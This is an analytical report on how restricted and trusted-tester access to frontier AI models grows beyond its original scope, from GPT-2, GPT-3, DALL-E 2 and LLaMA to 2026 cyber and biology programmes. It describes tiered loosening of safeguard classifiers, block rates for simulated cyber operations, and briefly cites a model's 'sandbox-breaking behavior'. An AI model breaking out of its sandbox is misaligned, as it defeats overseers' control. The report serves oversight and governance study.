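# Restricted and trusted-tester access to AI systems: how it expands beyond its original scope, and what controls that

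## What is restricted access to an AI system, and when does its growth count as creep?

Access to an AI system is restricted when only people or organisations that the developer or a government has approved may use it. Under general availability, any customer who accepts the ordinary terms may use it. The group of approved users can change quickly. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. By that October, an individual bug hunter on a paid plan could apply to use Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same family, through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a standing scheme for security professionals.

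Between April and October, who could hold the permission and which model it covered both changed. That alone doesn't show whether the change was good. A developer can start with a few users, learn from them and deliberately widen access. People call the growth creep when access widens without anyone asking whether the original reasons still hold, for example because a contract renews automatically, an account moves to a newer model by default, or an administrator keeps adding colleagues.

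### Why a developer holds a model back

Most restricted models in 2026 can find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic reported at the April launch of Mythos Preview that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The count is Anthropic's own, but the company said the maintainers had since patched the examples it described.

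Such a capability is dual-use, meaning that it serves protection and harm equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from someone looking for a way into a system. A filter that checks only the wording must either obstruct the programmer or help the intruder. An AI developer that knows who is asking can also use that information to decide whether to allow the request.

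Developers also hold a model back when they do not yet trust their own safeguards. In April, Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level cyber capabilities to everyone. A week later it announced a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which blocks dual-use cyber work, so a broad filter was apparently ready before a precise one.

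Restricted early access also gives defenders time to find and patch flaws before other companies have comparable models. Anthropic expected in June that many would have them within 6 to 12 months and might release them without protections. This reason for restricting access weakens as rivals catch up. It also supports letting more people in, because defenders without access get no head start. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

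The companies giving these reasons also sell the models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes "selective access" as a way to control the most capable models while still making money from them, and notes that the companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Their reasons may still be true, but an outsider should want to see the criteria for granting access.

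### What forms restriction takes

In the simplest form of restricted access, the developer invites users it has chosen, as Anthropic did with its first partners. A trusted-access programme instead takes applications, verifies the applicants and gives them models or capabilities that the public cannot have. For Anthropic's programme, individuals present a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. These checks establish who applicants are but reveal much less about what they will do, so the application also asks them to describe their security work.

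Many programmes have access tiers, levels with their own entry conditions and their own loosening of safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what the loosening amounts to, using a published flaw in the web software React:

- An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 who asks for a program that exploits the flaw gets a warning that the chat has been flagged, or an offer of something harmless, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions.
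- A verified defender using GPT-5.5 gets the working exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. The model still refuses to run the exploit against a live address.
- A user of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, gets a tool for attacking live targets, which the model has tried out on the local test server.

OpenAI did not intend this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so users at the top level mostly gain permission rather than capability.

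Access levels differ partly in how their safeguard classifiers behave. A safeguard classifier is an automated filter that examines requests and answers and flags or blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It supplements the model's own training to refuse. Classifiers miss some dangerous content and flag or block some harmless content, and Anthropic warns approved users that the filters will sometimes stop work that their tier allows.

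A developer can also put the model inside a product that gives customers its output but doesn't let them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes one such product, Claude Security. The customer selects a body of code, Mythos 5 scans it, and the customer receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. Anthropic argues that the worst risks arise when a malicious user can steer the model directly. That seems right, but the protection also depends on the customer actually owning the code, since a list of unpatched flaws is useful to an intruder too.

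Testing before release is the narrowest form of restricted access. Government testers or independent evaluators get the model early to look for dangerous capabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of such access. These range from "black-box" access, where evaluators send requests and read the answers with minimal information about the model, to "white-box" access, where they can examine its internals and receive comprehensive information about it. They argue that evaluators often get too little access and too little time, so expanding access in this case could make the release safer.

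Developers need records to supervise any of these arrangements. Data retention means keeping customers' requests and the answers for some period to look for misuse; under zero data retention, the developer keeps none. Businesses with confidential code have good reason to want zero data retention, but it makes misuse harder for developers to detect. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that its more permissive models may come with limits on zero data retention, particularly where customers reach them through another company's platform and OpenAI knows less about who is using them and why. Anthropic requires retention by default but exempts organisations that already hold an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, as long as they use the programme internally.

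### Hosted models and downloaded weights

These controls work best when the model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud partner operates. Users of a model hosted this way send requests over the internet and never get a copy of it. Developers can instead hand over the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without further permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places release options on a spectrum from models that nobody outside the developer can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone may download.

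*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that a developer that hosts a model can track users and cap how much they use it, whereas downloads are hard to track. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) adds that developers of closed models can "in theory" reduce or block access after misuse, while a release of weights is irreversible. Developers may not use that power, but Anthropic did in June 2026, when it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after a White House directive against their use by foreign nationals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Developers can't switch off downloaded copies, so Meta could not withdraw LLaMA after its weights leaked in 2023 from the researchers it had approved.

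Partial remedies exist for weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists watermarks and methods for tracing which model a modified copy descends from, but notes that people can defeat both with some effort. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep the most capable systems behind hosted interfaces or structured agreements, with identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access. Revoking access stops future use but does not retrieve exploits the model has already written.

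### Five dimensions of scope

The scope of a permission is everything it covers, and it has five dimensions. Anthropic's programmes in late 2026 supply an example of each.

| Dimension | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Who | The Red Team Access tier covers up to 75 people, all from the team named in the application (Anthropic). |
| For which uses | A security firm may work on its own systems. Work for clients needs a separate approval (Anthropic). |
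| Through which channels | A customer whose Claude Security scans run on Mythos 5 does not thereby get Mythos 5 in other products (Anthropic). |
| With which model and safeguards | In October the tiers covered Mythos 5.1 and "new models moving forward" (Anthropic). By early December the list included Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic). |
| For how long | The programme's help page gives no end date for an approval, though Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw it (Anthropic). |

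Access can grow on one dimension without growing on the others. The number of users is the easiest to count, and announcements tend to lead with it, but access also grows when the same 50 firms receive a much stronger model.

### Telling planned growth from creep

Scope creep is growth on any of these dimensions without a new decision based on stated criteria. Growth in a real programme was planned if the people running it foresaw the growth, someone with authority decided on it using criteria set in advance, and supervision increased to match.

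Expansion of access counts as creep when nobody decided to allow it. Asking whether the expansion was foreseen and is supervised can still reveal problems that formal approval hides. An unforeseen expansion may be a sensible response to an emergency, provided that someone weighed it first. An expansion that a committee approved without assigning anyone to supervise it is not creep, but it may be more dangerous than many cases of creep.

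Foresight has to mean more than expecting growth. Anthropic wrote in April that it intended its project "to grow in scope". OpenAI wrote in May that it expected access to broaden as identity checks, limits on approved uses and monitoring improved. Only OpenAI's sentence names conditions, and it gives no level at which they would count as met. The principle in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" has the same problem. It's a good principle, but outsiders can't hold anyone to it without numbers or at least named checks.

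Three invented cases show how the test works.

A developer gives the security teams of 20 hospitals access to a model that finds security flaws. The agreement allows 80 more hospitals to join after three months if the filters block a listed set of attacks by outside testers and staff review every flagged request within a day. At that point, the developer's safety committee confirms that both conditions have been met, records the result, hires more reviewers and admits the 80. This is planned growth, as admitting 800 would be if the criteria and review capacity had been set for that number.

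A university laboratory gets access to a biology model for six people to use on a one-year vaccine project. The head of the laboratory shares the login with new students. The developer retires the old model and moves every account to its successor. The login keeps working after the project ends. Two years later, 40 people are using a far more capable model for unrelated research, some of them through an app that a student built, while the same part-time employee at the developer briefly checks the logs. Access has crept on all five dimensions through small, convenient steps that nobody with authority decided on.

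The third case is mixed. A developer lets a security company build a model into a scanner for its customers, after a review against written criteria and with extra monitoring for the new traffic. The contract covers "the current model and its successors". Six months later, the old model is automatically replaced by a successor that can also write working exploits, and no one reviews the arrangement again. The growth in customers was planned, but the growth in capability was creep, because nobody made a fresh decision when the more dangerous model arrived, even though the contract mentioned successors. The test therefore has to be applied to each dimension separately, since a single verdict on the whole scheme would miss either the planned growth or the creep.

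### The nearest scholarly concept

Writers on surveillance and databases have long complained of "function creep", the spread of a system beyond its original purpose. In *The concept of function creep*, Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". In a longer abstract, he says that function creep differs from innovation because people have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as transformative, and so have not had the discussion it calls for.

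Unlike function creep as Koops defines it, scope creep does not require the system's activity to change in kind. A programme that grows from 50 users to 5,000, all doing the same work, has the same function as before, yet it can count as scope creep. It can count even if everyone noticed the growth, provided nobody decided on it. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) comes closer to this definition in its later gloss on Koops, which describes function creep as expansion "without an explicit decision". Koops also treats "function creep" as a pejorative that people use to force a debate, whereas "scope creep" describes how a permission grew, and some permissions that grew by accident may have done more good than harm.

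An essay from the AI Now Institute objects to treating function creep as an exception, because the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. That is a fair warning for AI models, which their makers sell as general-purpose tools. It is also a reason to look at decisions about expansion, because if expansion is normal, an observer learns very little from the fact that it happened.

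Koops's definition covers a case that a test of decisions can miss. Every few months, a committee may approve a new model for existing users, using a form with criteria and a signature, without noticing that the permission has changed in kind. The committee has done its job under the definition of scope creep but not under Koops's, because the discussion that the change called for never took place.

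## How did earlier limited releases of AI models end?

Developers limited AI models to selected users years before the programmes of 2026. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI held back three models for a time and Meta held back one, but the public could eventually use all four. The models generated text or images, and OpenAI worried mostly about disinformation and fake images, whereas developers in 2026 worry about working exploits. Both companies still had to decide when to give more people access and on what evidence, as developers do now.

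### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that can write whole paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, while the full model had 1.5 billion. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May and one with 774 million in August. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

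Anyone could download each version as it appeared, so the release expanded in model size rather than in who had access. OpenAI also shared the larger versions with selected partners before releasing them. By August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the model's text, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise the model's writing after someone had retrained it on a particular subject.

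For the May release, OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily people could use each model size, how strong legitimate demand was, and how soon others would publish something similar. It thought the new version was riskier than the first, but that many others could already train an equivalent model. In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version might change that. This was the closest it came to saying what would stop the process, and it did not say how bad the findings or misuse would have to be.

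That omission mattered in November, when OpenAI released the full model despite several uncomfortable findings. The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August the company had written that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but it had never made that figure a condition of release.

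OpenAI found Cornell's survey more reassuring. It asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. OpenAI cited the small gain over the August version as a reason to release the full model. That comparison was sensible for judging the final release, since the August version was already public and nobody could withdraw it. But the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the May version, more than four times the gain OpenAI cited. If a developer compares each release only with the one before it, small increases can add up to a large one that nobody has assessed.

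OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but admitted it could not know of every threat. Other developers had released larger models since August, so holding GPT-2 back longer would have protected very little. OpenAI said it had kept to its original schedule anyway, to show other developers a complete staged release. The expansion was fairly well planned, in that OpenAI foresaw each step, decided on it and published its reasons. But OpenAI had no criteria that could have led it to stop the expansion.

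### GPT-3: a waiting list of 17 months

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, the next model. On 11 June 2020 it opened an interface through which approved customers could send text to the model and get text back. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the offer as a free two-month private trial. The waiting list lasted until 18 November 2021.

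OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its model instead of releasing the weights. It needed the income, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and hosting the model let it respond to misuse. It thought starting small and planning to "broaden access over time" was safer than publishing a model it could not take back. OpenAI therefore announced at launch that access would expand, but did not say what conditions had to be met first.

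Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI asked how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer would deal with misuse. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) reports that OpenAI considered extracting keywords from a passage generally safe, banned spam, and decided case by case on tools that wrote social media posts.

OpenAI's waitlist for GPT-3 was admitting many people well before it ended. By March 2021 customers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, and OpenAI counted "tens of thousands" of developers, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Eight months later, OpenAI removed the waitlist and opened access to any developer in a supported country. It still reviewed the applications they built, and it barred adult content altogether because its system could not reliably separate harmful from acceptable material.

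To support the step, OpenAI (2021) cited its monitoring, a free content filter and models that followed instructions better, but it gave no figures on misuse. The following March, it reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3. Their purposes were often ones it had not expected, or had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, so it had capped the length of the model's answers. When it tried longer answers with a few customers, it found that the cap had made little difference to violations.

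This is a good argument for letting people in, because OpenAI had guessed wrong about misuse and found out by having users. The figure is much weaker as evidence that ending the waiting list was safe, because it appeared after the decision, counts only the people OpenAI caught, and comes without a total number of users to compare it with. OpenAI had said from the start that individual customers would lose access for harassment, deception and spam, among other things, but it had not named a level of misuse at which it would stop admitting customers.

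The permitted uses also widened later. Shevlane reports that OpenAI wanted to stop outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, though it would probably accept one that answered only mathematics questions. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

### DALL-E 2: from 200 people to everyone in six months

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in April 2022, according to an archived company timeline (OpenAI, 2022). On 18 May, Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. OpenAI published more evidence for this expansion than for any later one. Jang reported that users had made over 3 million images. Less than 0.05% of the images downloaded or shared publicly had been flagged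 as possible violations of the rules, and human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those flags, which is fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images.

OpenAI measured this low rate among artists it had picked because it trusted them, and the rate leaves out whatever the filter missed. It was weak evidence of how strangers would behave, so admitting them 1,000 at a time was a sound way to find out.

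On 20 July OpenAI announced that it would invite a million people "over the coming weeks". Inviting that many at the pace it had set in May would have taken about 19 years. OpenAI also expanded the permitted uses that day, letting users buy extra images and use their pictures commercially. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists safety work done during the preview: more accurate filters, the removal of the most explicit pictures from the training data, and a ban on uploading realistic faces. It gives no new violation rate, although two months of admitting users from the waiting list should have provided enough data to calculate one.

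OpenAI ended the waiting list on 28 September, the day SiliconANGLE published *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day. At the May rate, reviewers would have confirmed up to 300 violations a day if users had downloaded all of those images. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributes the removal of the waiting list to stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse, again without numbers. OpenAI had also relaxed its limit on faces because of new safety software.

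Five weeks later, OpenAI also let developers build the model into their own products. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reports more than 3 million users by then. The company's announcements never specified what rate of violations would slow the expansion. In May, OpenAI hoped to speed up as it gained confidence, but outsiders could not tell from the announcements how much confidence was enough.

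### LLaMA: an ending that nobody chose

Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers in February 2023. Within days the weights were available to anyone with an internet connection. The limit on who had access failed first, and the other limits failed with it, because anyone with a copy could use it for any purpose, in any product and for as long as they kept it. Meta did not choose to widen access, so it offered no evidence to justify doing so, and a stopping rule would not have helped. The episode fits the definition of scope creep, although the change was sudden.

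Shevlane had warned a year earlier that a developer who gives information to a chosen group cannot be sure the group will keep it private. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* records that they leaked after 12 days. That paper, which appeared shortly before LLaMA, calls the gating of downloadable models unreliable, because researchers share things within their own circles, but still a useful barrier. That seems fair for a model that would do modest harm if it leaked, but a barrier that may last less than two weeks is weak justification for sharing the weights of a more dangerous one.

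### What researchers made of these releases

The releases gave researchers ideas about how developers should release a model, most of them about the beginning of the process. OpenAI's 2019 technical report on GPT-2 presented staged release as a way to give the developer and its partners time to study risks and benefits while the public has a smaller model, before the next size comes out. This works only if someone uses the time and the results can change the next decision. GPT-2's partners did study the model, but because there was no threshold, it is hard to say what results would have been bad enough to change the decision.

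*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access to a model. Outside auditors who depend on a developer for access may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering, and a board would protect them better than an invitation from the company does. But the board would choose only the early users, so a developer could accept it and still open the model to the public whenever it liked.

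Shevlane shifted the discussion from what developers publish to what users can do. Under "structured access", people can use a model in limited ways without receiving the model itself. The developer needs use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction, which keep users from altering or copying it to escape those rules. Shevlane gave GPT-3 as an early example but excluded GPT-2, because OpenAI had only chosen which files to publish and had no control over them afterwards.

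He also explained why withholding part of a model rarely works. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users who could find replacement code online had full use of the model and the rest could not use it at all, so the omission did not separate good uses from bad ones.

Shevlane treats the ability to withdraw access as one of the main advantages of hosting a model, but he says much less about widening access. He suggests that governments or independent bodies could set standards for what to make available and to whom, which would at least take the decision away from the company selling the model. He doesn't say what evidence a developer should have before expanding from a hundred users to a million.

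*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, by Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI, describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. One of them is staged release. A model can move between levels, as GPT-2 did when it went from staged release to downloadable. Solaiman found no standard length for the stages, though she thought serious research on social effects usually needs several weeks and sometimes years. She also wrote that there was no clear standard for when a system is safe for broad release. Without one, a developer can use the levels to describe a model's current access but not to decide whether to change it.

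Her paper does include a withdrawal. In 2022 Meta released a language model called Galactica with a public demonstration, then took the demonstration down within three days of the release, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation.

A year after LLaMA, academics still could not study the largest commercial models without structured access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports such access and recommends standard procedures for granting it. It leaves open who should watch for misuse and how these programmes should adapt as the technology advances.

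### What the four endings can and cannot tell us

Limited releases of this period commonly ended in general availability, usually because the developer intended this. OpenAI expanded access to GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 through announced decisions, while LLaMA's weights leaked. Four well-known cases, three of them from one company, are not enough to estimate how often each outcome occurred. They also leave out programmes that developers may have closed quietly, and models such as Google's image generator Imagen, which was announced in 2022 without access for outsiders.

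Nobody designed these releases to measure whether general availability did harm. OpenAI counted the violations it detected, but that count can rise because people behave worse or because the filters improve. In *Lessons learned*, OpenAI conceded that measuring the social impact of its interface was even harder than classifying single answers, and that its internal studies had "often raised more questions than answers". The absence of an obvious disaster is some evidence in favour of opening up, particularly for GPT-2, because comparable models were already public. It is weak evidence about spam, fraud or propaganda, where the damage is spread thinly and victims rarely know which tool the culprit used.

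The waiting lists could have provided better evidence. OpenAI could have admitted people to DALL-E 2 in random batches, had reviewers examine a sample of unflagged images as well as flagged ones, and compared each batch with the first 200 trusted users before inviting the million. This would not have detected every harm that occurred outside the service, but it would have shown whether the new users broke the rules more often than the original ones.

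## How far have the access programmes of 2026 grown?

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic went from inviting about 50 organisations to taking applications from individual security researchers. By November, companies that had never applied could also have its restricted model scan their code. OpenAI opened its programme as a pilot in February, and nine months later it said that "thousands" of security professionals were taking part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

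Both companies were open about their intention to expand. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its partnership with those first organisations, it said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview "generally available", but that its eventual goal was to let users deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". The limit applied only to Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could sell a successor to the public without contradicting that statement. OpenAI set no limit on growth in February and expected its programme to change as it learned from early participants.

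### Anthropic: from invited partners to open applications

Glasswing began on 7 April with eleven outside launch partners, mostly large technology companies, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test compiled programs, secure individual devices and carry out penetration tests (authorised simulated attacks). It said the work would continue for "many months" and set no end date. It also offered up to $100 million of free use and published a price for later use, so it evidently expected partners to keep using the model.

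Eight weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. This brought the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The new partners included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, which the first group had largely lacked. Anthropic said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

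Anthropic mostly planned this expansion, in that it foresaw the growth, decided on it and could say what the new members had in common. But it published that criterion along with the decision, so nobody outside could have used it beforehand to predict or dispute the result. The announcement reports the flaws the first partners found, but not whether any partner had misused the model or let others access it. It also describes no extra monitoring for a group four times the size, so outsiders can't tell whether supervision grew too.

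The range of permitted work was also growing. By June, many partners were using the model to write patches and check software before release, both of which fall within the original aim of fixing weaknesses. Anthropic also suggested using it to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent certain memory errors. That still serves security, but it is close to ordinary programming, and a company that uses a restricted model for ordinary programming will want to give more of its staff access.

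The following week, Anthropic gave vetted partners access to Mythos 5 and the public access to the more heavily filtered Fable 5. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5 as an update of Mythos Preview that the company hoped to open up "more broadly in the future". A US export-control directive soon interrupted access, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.

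The release of Fable 5 was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that wider release would depend on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic had not said how well the safeguards had to work, and it has since relaxed them. In early testing, Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than the version before it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the company has removed false alarms without giving the public anything dangerous. The drop in blocked requests can't confirm this, because blocks would also fall if the filters had started to miss real attacks.

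On 21 August, Anthropic began running its scanning product, Claude Security, on its restricted model, Mythos 5, for any customer with an Enterprise plan. The product had previously run on public models, and the change added no charge beyond normal usage. An administrator could switch the product on without anyone vetting the company as a defender. Anthropic also announced that security firms would build Mythos 5 into their own products, though in August those were still "coming soon".

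Because these customers can't instruct the model, Anthropic was relying on restrictions in the product where it had previously relied on knowing the user. Koops might call this change transformative, but Anthropic announced it and argued for it in public, so it was not creep under his definition or under the test of decisions. Anthropic said that it and its partners had measures to keep the model within its intended task, but it gave no results from testing them, which left its evidence weak.

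The largest change in who could apply came on 6 October. Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which according to an earlier version of Anthropic's help page had covered only its less restricted Opus and Sonnet models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the three tiers of the new programme:

- Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
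- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks, and only organisations can have it.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. It is for a limited group of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

Anthropic announced this expansion in advance, in both June and August, and published conditions for each tier when it opened the tiers. Of all its steps, this one comes closest to planned growth. Admitting individuals was also a smaller step than it sounds, because an approved individual gets far less help with a multistage attack than an approved red team does. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each, under the settings for different tiers. Without any approval, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the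 first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. These results are only for Opus, though, and individuals can also use Mythos.

Glasswing's existing members moved to Specialized Access without a new approval for the models they already used. If their filters were already equally light, Anthropic only changed the name of their permission. If not, about 200 organisations were given looser safeguards because they had joined an earlier programme, and some of them may have no legitimate reason to test a power grid. Anthropic could show which is true by publishing what each member was allowed to do before and after the move.

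The merger also left Anthropic in charge of most admissions. In April, it had suggested that an independent body might be best suited to such work "in the medium term". Six months later, the US government was the only outside party known to have a say in admissions, and only in the top tier.

Two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) added another channel, a free service that scans open-source projects with its strongest models at the projects' request. It also started a programme that provides models and engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport. Anthropic conceded that Glasswing, though it had uncovered many flaws, had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. That is a candid reason for doing more, but Anthropic did not say how much reduction would be enough, so it could justify almost any later expansion.

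### From cybersecurity to biology

By November, Anthropic was offering the restricted model for a second kind of work, biology. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers access to Mythos 5.2. The public model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and redirects them to Opus 5, an older model. This obstructs many honest scientists, so they have good reason to apply to the program.

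Anthropic's own results suggest that these verified biologists benefit mainly from avoiding filters that would otherwise stop much of their work, and only slightly from a better model. On a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Opus 5.5, a generally available model, scored 82.6% when Anthropic switched off its safeguards.

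Glasswing's original terms covered only security, although Anthropic had mentioned "myriad other benefits" of such models in April. Biology was therefore a new use, and a separate programme was the right way to introduce it, because biologists have to apply as biologists and someone at Anthropic has to consider the risks of biology. Telling security customers that they could now use the model for biology too would have stretched permissions Anthropic had granted for other reasons. On the product page, Anthropic does not say how many life scientists have access or what level of risk would lead it to stop admitting more.

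### OpenAI: a pilot that became a permanent programme

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber was open to individuals as well as organisations from its launch on 5 February. Security professionals who verified their identity could use GPT-5.3-Codex with fewer obstacles. Teams that wanted more capable or more permissive models could ask to join a separate, invitation-only scheme. OpenAI called the whole arrangement a pilot but set no date for ending or reviewing it.

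On 14 April, less than ten weeks later, OpenAI announced that it was "scaling up" to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It added tiers and offered users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also help users analyse compiled software without its source code. Defenders use this technique to study malware, but attackers also use it on other people's products.

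OpenAI had clearly decided on this expansion, but its announcement reports no findings from the pilot. It doesn't include how many people had joined, how many OpenAI had rejected or how often it had caught misuse. When OpenAI sped up admissions to DALL-E 2 in May 2022, it at least published a violation rate.

The April announcement also shows why it is hard to tell whether growth in the number of users is planned. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted automated checks to replace manual decisions over time. Under such a system, every admission can follow stated criteria without anyone deciding how large the programme should be. The growth counts as planned if someone has worked out how many users the company can supervise and will pause admissions at that number. Without such a limit, a programme can grow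 beyond what the company can supervise, even if every member met the conditions.

In late April, OpenAI published an action plan with five aims. The first two were "democratizing cyber defense" and coordination across government and industry. By June the company said it had partnerships with seven countries, including Australia, France and Japan, and with EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*. A government partnership does not by itself show which officials can use which model, so these agreements can't be added to a count of users.

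On 7 May, OpenAI offered its next cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a narrower group, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. It recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access to everyone else in the programme. The new model would help with attacks on live targets that the recommended one refused, so limiting it to fewer users was a cautious way to widen the permitted work.

In May, OpenAI said it did not intend the preview model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. That reassurance no longer held in June, when OpenAI released an update that it called "more permissive and more capable". The updated model did modestly better than GPT-5.5, reproducing 85.6% of the known flaws in a set of test environments, compared with 81.8%. CyberMaterial reported that only about 30 partners had the update at first and that OpenAI planned to admit more in the coming months.

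The more important step in June extended the benefits of access to security vendors' customers. Approved organisations had mainly used OpenAI's cyber models on systems that they owned or had permission to test. Under a new partner programme, vendors could use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products and services they sold. OpenAI chose the vendors, who then chose their own customers. This deliberate expansion probably reached small organisations that would never have applied themselves, but OpenAI now depended partly on the vendors to know whose systems the model was examining.

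On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red provides models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Individuals could apply for both tiers, whereas Anthropic later excluded individuals from its two higher tiers.

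OpenAI measured what share of advanced requests, such as those for exploit chains and ways around a login, would be completed at each access tier. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary filters and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. Removing the filters made little difference because the model itself had learned to refuse these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. A researcher with access to both cyber models could therefore now get nearly all of these requests answered, even if the programme had admitted no one new.

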